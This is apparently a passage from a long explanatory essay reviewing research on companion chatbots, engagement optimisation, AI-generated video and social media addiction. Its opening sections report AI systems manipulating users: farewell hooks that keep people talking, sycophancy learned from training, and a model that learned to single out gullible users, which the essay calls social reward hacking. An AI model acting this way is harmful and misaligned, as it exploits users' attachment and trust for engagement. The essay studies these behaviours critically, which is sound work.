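Three of the five tactics also raised people's intention to leave the app for good, which gives companies a reason to drop them. The "one more thing" hook held people longest and did not make them more inclined to leave, so companies have no such reason to drop it, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

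### Did anyone intend it?

Chai chose to optimise for engagement, but used a reward model to identify which replies would achieve it. OpenAI did not intend its model to flatter users, but it chose the training signal and released the update despite its testers' doubts. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to single out gullible users without being instructed to.

The origin of the farewell replies is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues often describe them as tactics that apps deploy, but leave open whether they came from developers' instructions, optimisation or a side effect of training. Role-play is another possible source. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and some may have written their characters to be possessive. Role-play can't be the whole explanation, since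 Replika offers a single companion and still had a rate of 31 per cent.

The rates also don't match the companies' known interest in engagement. Chai, which had published its methods for prolonging conversations, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, though it may have changed those methods by 2025. A company could determine how much engagement training and the character's instructions each contribute to its own app's rate by sending the same farewells to its model before and after that training, with and without those instructions.

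Whether the behaviour comes from an instruction or from training makes no difference to the user who stays up late, but it does affect the remedy. A developer can quickly delete an instruction, whereas behaviour learned in training may return in another form, as it did with the booking assistant. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people know to guard against a scammer but may not notice the slow effect of a relationship they value.

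Lack of intent is also a weaker excuse once a company knows what its product does. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

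## What does regular use of companion chatbots do to people?

A chatbot can keep people talking without making them worse off, so to test the fourth premise, researchers have to compare how people fare with and without it. They have run several randomised trials. Experiments lasting minutes or days have generally found that a chatbot relieves loneliness. The largest month-long trial found that a warmer chatbot did not improve people's emotional or social health, although they became more attached to it.

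### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to a companion chatbot. One experiment compared this with talking to a person, watching YouTube videos and doing nothing. The companion relieved loneliness about as well as the person did and better than the videos, and people underestimated how much it would help. In another experiment, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week.

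The researchers also built their own companion and compared it with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler bot limited to basic tasks. The chatbot's skill at conversation explained some of the relief, but feeling heard (the sense that somebody has understood and respected what one says) explained more. In an article on the research, Schoenberger quotes a marketing professor who calls it the first rigorous causal evidence that companions can provide "momentary relief from loneliness".

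In a two-week trial with students, texting with a human stranger eased loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the chatbot did improve students' mood. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, one group texted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, another texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier sessions. The result doesn't necessarily contradict De Freitas and colleagues, since a stranger has time to become a friend over two weeks of texting but not in a single conversation.

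Many users say that companions help them. De Freitas and colleagues cite a survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student and felt that the app gave them a lot of support. In 18 interviews for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), people described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. The same study linked companion use to more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. Users may have felt worse or become more willing to talk about how they felt.

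Users can judge better than anyone whether a conversation comforted them, but the longer trials matter because users can't know how the same year would have gone without a chatbot.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In the largest of these trials, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how 3,534 UK adults respond to a chatbot that seeks a relationship with them (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Such a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own, gradually discloses more about itself and signals that it is invested in the user.

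The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. While a language model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which corresponds to some trait. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations as the model runs:

*a*′ = *a* + *λv*

Here *a* is the original list of activations, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. In an invented example, three of the activations are (2, 5, −1) and the matching part of the vector is (0.4, −0.2, 0.6). A dose of 0.5 changes the activations to (2.2, 4.9, −0.7), and a dose of −0.5 changes them to (1.8, 5.1, −1.3). A real model has thousands of activations at each step.

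To find *v*, the researchers generated thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then trained *v* so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, at five doses from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (very warm and personal). In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as steadily warmer as the dose rose, while its replies stayed coherent.

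Instructing a model to be friendly would have been easier than steering it, but users can override such instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for strongly steered models.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. In effect, the trials compared a warm, rather flattering chatbot with a cold, less flattering one.

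In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a subject (their emotional life or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

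### What changed over four weeks

The table compares the warm versions (doses above 0) with the cold ones (doses below 0). All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm versions' lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
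| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |

The warm versions lost about two thirds of their lead in engagement by the twentieth session. Roughly half of the loss came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the other half from people getting used to the cold ones. A company that compared the two in a single session would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. Training on human feedback usually relies on such early judgements.

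People found the chatbot most engaging at a warmth dose of 0.5, which also produced the strongest attachment and the greatest wish for future AI companionship. At a dose of 1, the chatbot started to put people off. With addictive drugs, by contrast, a larger dose usually produces more dependence. Because engagement and attachment peaked at the same dose, a company that adjusted warmth to maximise users' ratings could arrive at the level that attaches them most without measuring attachment.

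Commercial models seem to be moving towards that level. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had another AI model score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The typical model released in 2025 scored about the same as the trial's chatbot at a dose of 0.28. The researchers did not test whether people became more attached to the newer models.

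### Did people want it more while liking it less?

Kirk and colleagues interpret the rising sadness and falling appeal as a sign that participants still wanted the chatbot even as they liked it less, as can happen in addiction. They recognise that novelty also wears off in good friendships while attachment deepens. But they argue that people in a deepening friendship feel increasingly understood, whereas these participants felt less understood as the weeks passed.

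The pattern is real but modest. People became sadder whichever version of the chatbot they used, mostly in the final week, when they knew they were about to lose it. Some may have been sorry to lose a pleasant routine or a paid task, but everyone had the same schedule and pay, so that can't explain why people with the warm versions were sadder than people with the cold ones. However, sadness at losing the chatbot is a weaker sign of wanting it than continued use would be. People with warm versions also still felt more understood, on average, than people with cold ones.

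The researchers also looked for behavioural signs of attachment. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they reported more sadness than the others (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that the goodbyes were more than ordinary politeness.

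People said goodbye most often when the chatbot was moderately warm, but they did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm versions as a group than to the cold ones. Many also said goodbye to the coldest version, and 16 per cent of them felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent of those who said goodbye to the other versions.

For 23 per cent of participants, sadness rose over the month while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate is one for every 11 when they compare people discussing emotional topics with a warm version to people discussing politics with a cold one. The 23 per cent is not a rate of addiction, because it counts only the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose liking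 fell slightly would be counted the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot but couldn't bear to stop.

### Wellbeing, memory and the limits of the trials

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connections and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations, give or take 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04, small enough to be due to chance. The warm versions lifted people's mood more than the cold ones right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the four weeks.

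People who talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, or about the difference between the 48th and 50th percentiles. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with the people who had only one session. The emotional conversations had made no difference, and the political ones seemed to have helped. Talking about feelings may therefore have taken the place of more helpful conversations rather than caused direct harm. But this comparison is across the two trials, and it is also the only one between a month of chatting and almost none.

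People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had no clear effect on how much they liked it or on their health. Even when the chatbots had no memory, people thought the warm versions remembered them better than the cold ones did. The researchers suggest that a warm manner creates an illusion of being known.

Spending five to ten minutes a day with an assigned chatbot is also very different from spending every evening with a chosen character. The participants were a cross-section of UK adults, so serious harm to a few vulnerable people, such as families allege in lawsuits over deaths, might not show up in the averages. Because the researchers fixed the amount of use, the trial cannot show whether warmth makes people use a chatbot more. The result is incomplete by the working test of exploitation, which requires more use together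 with lower wellbeing or endorsement. Warmth increased demand for AI companionship but neither improved nor reduced wellbeing.

### How relief can leave no lasting gain

The loneliness experiments measured how people felt straight after a conversation, whereas the month-long trial asked them about the past fortnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 10 points out of 100 and that the relief fades steadily to nothing over four hours. A questionnaire straight after the conversation would record the full 10 points. But the relief averages 5 points over the four hours and only 1.25 over a 16-hour waking day, which a questionnaire about the past fortnight could easily miss.

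Now suppose the conversation replaces a phone call to a sister, which would have lowered the day's average loneliness by 2 points. The person ends up 0.75 points lonelier over the day than if they had called, even though they are right that the chatbot helps every time. If the conversation replaces an hour of doing nothing, they keep the whole benefit of 1.25 points a day, which may be well worth having for a housebound person with nobody to call.

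The studies also use different comparisons. De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with videos or with doing nothing, whereas Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones. If warm and cold chatbots both relieved loneliness a little, the difference between them would still be close to zero.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever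 group they were in. Because the researchers did not assign the extra use, this correlation could equally mean that heavier use harmed people or that people who were already doing badly used the chatbot more.

### People who confide in chatbots

Studies of people who already use companions cover longer and more intense relationships than the trials do, but cause and effect are harder to separate in them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12 per cent of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

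People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing. This association is partly due to the intensity scale, which covers emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent. At the same level of intensity, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing than people who used them for other reasons.

The paper's best-known finding is about self-disclosure, meaning how willingly people share personal thoughts and experiences. Leaving out terms for age, sex and similar factors, its estimate is

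*W* = constant − 0.28*C* + 0.08*D* − 0.38*CD*

where *W* is wellbeing, *C* is 1 for someone whose main reason is companionship and 0 for everyone else, and *D* is self-disclosure in standard deviations above the average. For most users *C* is 0, so an extra standard deviation of disclosure goes with wellbeing that is 0.08 higher. For those seeking companionship it goes with wellbeing that is 0.30 lower, since 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30. Among people, confiding in others usually goes with higher wellbeing. According to Stanford University (2026), Zhang and Zhao suspect that one reason for the difference is that a chatbot can't confide anything in return.

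The equation makes this result look more solid than it is. The result rests on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, the link with disclosure was weaker and no longer statistically significant. They also surveyed everyone only once, and acknowledge that they cannot establish cause.

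Unhappiness could lead people to use chatbots, rather than the other way round. Of the chats in which users disclosed a lot, 61 per cent involved emotional distress and 18 per cent suicidal thoughts. People who tell a chatbot they want to die were probably unhappy before they opened the app. A single survey therefore can't support the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), even with its "may".

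The study weakens one argument for companion chatbots, that they make up for a lack of friends. People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but those who did showed no sign of a smaller shortfall in wellbeing.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey reported less time with other people and lower wellbeing. To estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing was accounted for by spending less time with people, the researchers multiplied the association between chatbot use and time with people (−0.17) by the association between time with people and wellbeing (about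 0.14). The result is about −0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny.

The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so chatbot use may have reduced that time, or people who had lost company may have turned to chatbots. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't show what happened to the people who left.

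Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and using them may then make the loneliness worse. Researchers reached this conclusion after tracking people over several months, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*. They urged caution because their analyses were exploratory, and in one of them greater chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later.

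### When a companion changes or disappears

Replika's users learned in February 2023 that a company can alter a companion overnight. A Vice article cited by Kirk and colleagues described users in crisis after the app's erotic role-play changed, which they experienced as sudden rejection. Later that year, Business Insider reported that people were grieving for their AI lovers after another app, Soulmate, abruptly shut down. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Scientific American notes that Replika charges for relationship types such as partner or spouse, so some of the users who felt rejected had probably paid for a romantic companion.

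The reaction to the loss of GPT-4o was larger, although OpenAI sold it as a general assistant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called its successors "cold" and "soulless", and that the backlash led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back temporarily for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, quotes a user who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today", and regretted not having the chance to say goodbye.

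Some users protested for reasons other than grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected reactions in Japanese and English, quotes one user who had cried all morning and another who complained that the new model struggled with reasoning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. About 15 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15 per cent were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. People who minded less presumably posted less, so we can't tell from these studies how common grief was among GPT-4o's users.

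Grief is good evidence that users' attachment was real, but it doesn't show that the relationship was bad for them, since people also grieve for friends and pets. To find out whether GPT-4o had been helping its most attached users or holding them back, researchers would need to know how lonely those users were before the switch and again several months later, once the shock had passed.

The withdrawals reveal a harm that short loneliness experiments can't detect, because participants expect those experiments to end on schedule. A human friend may also change or leave, but a company's update can change or remove the companions of thousands of people on the same day.

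## Does generated entertainment hold attention better than human-made work?

Companion chatbots write something new for each user, and several companies want to do the same with video, images and games. Emerj, a market-research firm, predicts in an undated essay that AI will supply whatever feeling a person wants on demand, and that this will be so irresistible that most people will spend most of their lives in virtual worlds. The commercial record so far gives little support to such a strong claim. Millions of people tried the two best-known apps for AI-made video, but far fewer kept using them.

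### What a generator can do that a feed cannot

If somebody always watches car-park arguments to the end, a feed has to make do with the arguments that people happened to film. A generator could make a new one. It could then make one version with louder voices and another that starts in mid-shout, and base the next video on whichever the person watched for longer. The full process is a loop with four steps:

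1. *Generate*: a model makes several versions of an item.
2. *Show*: the product puts them in front of people.
3. *Measure*: the software records what people do, such as how long they watch.
4. *Update*: the software adjusts the model, or the instructions it receives, towards the versions that did best.

Simply adding more videos would not hold attention much better. Suppose the appeal of videos to one viewer follows a normal distribution, and a perfect recommender always finds the best one available. On average, the best of a thousand videos is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9 and the best of a billion about 6.1. Large platforms already have an enormous supply, so a generator that made more videos of the same kind would add little. To do better, it would have to keep making variations on its most successful videos until it reached ones that hardly anyone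 would have made otherwise.

One viewer also provides very little data for tailoring videos. Suppose someone finishes 50 per cent of one type of video and 55 per cent of another. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance requires about 1,560 viewings of each type. A person who watches 30-second videos for 90 minutes a day sees 180 a day, so this comparison would take more than two weeks, and their tastes might have changed by then. A company can learn faster by pooling data from similar viewers, but then it tailors the videos less closely to each of them.

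### Which parts of the loop are in use

Generated text is the furthest along. Chai's companion app was already running all four steps in 2023, though it learned from its users as a group rather than individually.

Interactive character fiction also relies on generated text. People act out scenes with invented characters on Character.AI, and in November 2025 the company added Stories, a format in which the reader picks the characters and genre and decides what happens next. Character.AI's heavy traffic suggests that generated text has a much larger audience than generated video, though not all of that traffic is fiction.

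Advertising also comes close to a full loop. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), executives described a new tool that helps advertisers use data on how their ads perform to make their next "creative decision". More than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads. Advertisers still have a say in what to make next, and their goal is to sell something rather than to keep people watching all evening.

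AI can generate entertainment video and feeds can distribute it, but people still make the clips and post them. Meta's Vibes feed takes only AI-generated video. According to a Meta help page, users create the clips, post them publicly and remix one another's. So a person decides what the model should make, and other people see the same clip.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, predicted a "whole new category" of AI-made posts, according to Hays (2024) in *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*. A year later he described AI content as a third era of social media, after posts from friends and posts from creators, according to Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*. In July 2026 he told investors that Meta's new image and video models would open up a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

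In late 2026, a feed that makes each video for one viewer and adjusts the next to their response was still a proposal, though parts of it already existed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* says that the image model draws on Instagram for social context, and *Meta launches Pocket creative app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an app that makes small interactive "gizmos" from a typed request. But Zuckerberg spoke of the personalised universe as something to come, and on the same call Meta's finance chief credited double-digit growth in time spent on Instagram largely to better recommendations.

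### How Vibes and Sora fared

Meta launched Vibes in its Meta AI app in late September 2025. Daily users of the app rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks, according to estimates reported by Singh in *Meta Vibes AI video feed drives millions of new users*. Promotion on Facebook and Instagram may explain part of the rise, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users*. Zuckerberg said in October that retention looked good. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports that people were creating over ten times as much media in the app as before.

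Internal documents obtained by Business Insider, however, show that Vibes had only about 2 million daily users on 9 November. Briefly's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed* reports weekly growth of about 1 per cent, whereas Social Media Today reports a slight fall, so use was roughly flat six weeks after launch. About 702,000 of the daily users were in India and only 23,000 in Europe, where Vibes had just launched.

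Social Media Today compares Vibes's 2 million daily users with the roughly 30 million people who used the Meta AI app at some point in October. The daily figure is about 7 per cent of the monthly one, whereas around half is typical for a social app. The comparison is a bit unfair to Vibes, because the monthly total includes people who opened the app for other reasons. Molla, in *Meta's Vibes AI video feed has 2 million daily active users*, makes a simpler comparison with Threads, which Meta also promotes through Facebook and Instagram and which had 150 million daily users. Vibes later got its own app. A rough outside estimate in AppGoblin's *Vibes* put the Android version at 136,000 monthly users in July 2026.

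OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September 2025, along with the video model described in OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). People downloaded the app more than 8 million times in the last quarter of that year, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Fudan University. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the number of users reached about a million, soon fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the app, which was no longer available by 26 April.

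Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products. Altman gave much the same reason in remarks quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, though he insisted that he loved generated videos. The Decoder also cites copyright trouble and fears inside the company that low-quality engagement videos would damage its brand. In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing reviving the Sora model as a professional tool for film-makers, according to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026).

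Sora's costs show why video made for a single viewer is hard to sell. Sora cost a million dollars a day for 500,000 users, or about $2 per user a day. Meta's apps earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 from 3.6 billion daily users, or about 18 cents per user a day. On these rough figures, Sora cost about eleven times as much per user as Meta earns from ads. Showing a finished clip again costs very little, so a shared feed can spread the cost of making it over many viewers. A feed that made every clip for one person would lose that saving, though prices may fall enough that this no longer matters.

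The closure alone is weak evidence about attention, since a company short of chips might drop even a popular product. The loss of half the users and the flat use of Vibes are better evidence, and both count against the idea that AI-made video is irresistible in itself. They are weaker evidence against a full loop, because people were still choosing what to generate.

*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman "got addicted" to TikTok while studying it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. According to the headline, OpenAI killed Sora for the same reason, but the article's summary cites computing costs. If anything, the anecdote suggests that a good recommender with mostly human-made video was a stronger product than Sora.

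### AI-made video in ordinary feeds

AI-made video has done better on platforms where it competes with all other video. For its *AI Slop Report* (2025), Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. It also found that 278 of 15,000 of the world's most popular channels consisted entirely of low-quality AI video, and that those 278 had about 63 billion views in total. TikTok said in November 2025 that it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated, and announced a setting for people who wanted to see fewer of them.

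These totals show that the videos reach a large audience, but not that they hold attention better than human-made ones. AI makes videos so cheaply that a channel can post hundreds and rely on the recommender to pick out the few that do well. YouTube also counts a view as soon as a short video starts to play. A fair test would compare how long the same people watch AI-made and human-made videos that appear equally often in their feeds.

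### Images made to excite the brain

Neuroscientists have run the full loop with a brain cell in place of the viewer. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from cells in the part of a monkey's visual system that responds to objects and faces. They showed the monkey a batch of images that a generator had made from lists of numbers. They kept the lists whose images made the cell fire most, then recombined and slightly altered them to produce the next batch. After many rounds, the images excited the cells more than natural photographs did. Some looked a little like animals or people the monkey knew, and others like nothing in particular.

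Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) later extended this to people in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images*. They used a model of the brain's responses to design images for particular regions, then tested the images on people in a scanner. In one region that responds to faces, the synthetic images produced more activity than the best natural ones. Images designed for a particular person's brain also worked better on that person than images designed for the group or for somebody else.

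The cells that Ponce and colleagues studied help monkeys recognise what they are looking at, so a stronger response in those cells does not establish a stronger motive to look. The monkeys kept their eyes on the screen because they received drinks for doing so. To find out whether the images themselves motivated the monkeys, researchers would have to test whether a monkey would work, or give up a drink, to see them again.

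In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to pick sentences that would produce unusually high activity in the brain's language areas, and the sentences did so in new participants. Surprising, slightly awkward sentences tended to produce the strongest responses, probably because they took more effort to understand. A stronger response therefore doesn't mean that people would want to keep reading.

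Brain data could in principle speed up the loop. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, presents a model that predicts brain responses to films from their pictures, sound and dialogue. A company could use a model like this to score thousands of candidate videos without showing any to viewers. But it would then be optimising predicted brain activity, a proxy even further from what viewers want than watch time.

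### Does it matter who made it?

When people don't know who made it, AI-made work can already please them as much as human work, or more. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed ordinary readers poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or an AI 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think the readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler. Readers who know poetry well might have judged differently, and a high rating for one short poem doesn't mean that people would go on to read many more.

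In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures, randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. People liked the pictures more, and found them more beautiful and profound, when they were labelled human-made. Since all the pictures were AI-made, the difference must come from the label.

*People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 650 people read the first half of a story by ChatGPT. The researchers told half of them the truth and told the others that a human novelist had written it. Those who knew about the AI judged the story more harshly, calling it more predictable and less authentic. Yet they were willing to give up just as much money, and do just as much dull transcription work, to read the ending. People who disapprove of AI fiction may therefore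 keep reading it, which is another example of the gap between engagement and reflective preference. But everyone read the same story, so the experiment can't show whether AI stories hold readers better than human ones.

Each of these comparisons lasted only a few minutes, so novelty may have affected the results. Sora lost half its users within months, and the warm chatbots in the month-long trial lost most of their early lead. A generator can keep changing its output, but people may tire of the whole genre as well as individual clips.

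A video made for one viewer also gives them nothing to talk about with anyone else. WhatsApp set its all-time record, 30 million messages a second, during the 2026 World Cup final, when very many people were watching the same match. A company could use AI to make one series for everyone, so that viewers could talk about it with each other, but it would lose most of the personal tailoring that is supposed to make generated entertainment so hard to resist.

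## Is heavy use an addiction?

When Altman said he "got addicted" to TikTok, he used the word as most people do, for something they do more than they would like. Doctors define a behavioural addiction more narrowly, as a persistent pattern of activity, not involving a drug, with impaired control and serious harm. Three hours of scrolling on a Saturday falls far short of that. If most heavy users met the medical definition, hours of use would be evidence for the fourth premise, that users end up worse off. Few seem to meet it, although many more use these products for longer than they intend.

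### What doctors can diagnose

The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises gaming disorder in ICD-11, the current version of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists three features: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continuing or escalating gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's life, for instance at school, at work or in the family, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months.

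The definition doesn't specify a number of hours. A student who plays for 15 hours a week, has failed a year and keeps breaking his resolution to stop might meet it, even though another who plays for 30 hours, passes her exams and sees her friends doesn't.

The other main manual is the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two manuals treat gambling and gaming. Neither manual has a diagnosis for social media or chatbot use.

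| Activity | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Disorder | Disorder |
| Gaming | Disorder | Condition for further study |
| Social media | No diagnosis of its own | No diagnosis |
| Chatbots | No diagnosis of its own | No diagnosis |

ICD-11 has a residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that problematic social media use may belong there. A doctor could presumably use the category for a chatbot user too. Some researchers want a separate diagnosis. According to a 2025 journal *Editorial*, Moretta and Wegmann propose combining the usual criteria for addictive behaviour with two symptoms that may be specific to social media: a preference for socialising online and a fear of missing out.

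### How surveys arrive at a prevalence

Most estimates of how many people are addicted to social media come from questionnaires. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, one of the most popular, has six questions. People rate, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), how often they are preoccupied with social media, feel they need more of it, use it to escape bad moods, fail to cut down, feel distressed when it isn't available, and find that it harms their work or studies. Researchers then decide which answers count as symptoms and how many symptoms count as addiction.

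Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, gave the questionnaire to 573 British and 474 American adults and scored the same answers under four common rules. The most lenient rule classifies people as addicted if they answer 3 or more to at least four of the six questions. The strictest requires a 4 or 5 on all six. Depending on the rule, 1 to 15 per cent of the British sample and 0 to 11 per cent of the American sample were classified as addicted.

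Cheng and colleagues favour the lenient rule because it agreed best with a high-scoring group that a statistical method had picked out. But that group was identified from questionnaire answers, not by a doctor's examination. *Social media addiction as a mediator* cites a worldwide estimate of 24 per cent that is based on the lenient rule.

Other researchers add up the six answers and choose a cut-off. *Problematic social media use, digital health literacy, and psychological distress*, a study of Saudi adolescents, uses 18, while other studies use 24. Someone who gives the middle answer to every question scores 18, which makes them a problem user by the lower cut-off but leaves them six points short of the higher one. In *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*, a study of Omani schools, the "high addiction" group is everyone at or above the 75th percentile,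 so it contains about a quarter of the sample however the pupils behave. The researchers say that this is not a diagnosis, but other people can easily quote the figure without explaining how it was produced.

Having an official diagnosis for gaming disorder narrows the range of prevalence estimates, but they still differ. In a study of 188 people described in *Unraveling the Complexity of Internet Addiction*, 73 met the DSM's proposed criteria for gaming disorder and only 12 met those of ICD-11. The DSM version requires any five of nine symptoms, whereas ICD-11 requires all of its features. *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* reports that rates of problematic gaming ranged from 0.16 to 21.76 per cent across 53 studies that used various older criteria, with a pooled figure of 3.05 per cent. Part of that spread comes from differences in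 who was surveyed, since a survey of gamers will find a higher share of problem gamers than a survey of the public.

### People who call themselves addicted

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American Instagram users how addicted they felt, and separately assessed their symptoms. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5 per cent agreed substantially. Only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. That is about eight people, so the true share could easily be 1 or 4 per cent, but even 4 per cent would be far below 18 per cent.

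Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media contribute to the gap. They found that, over three years, 4,383 American news articles contained the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 contained "social media habit".

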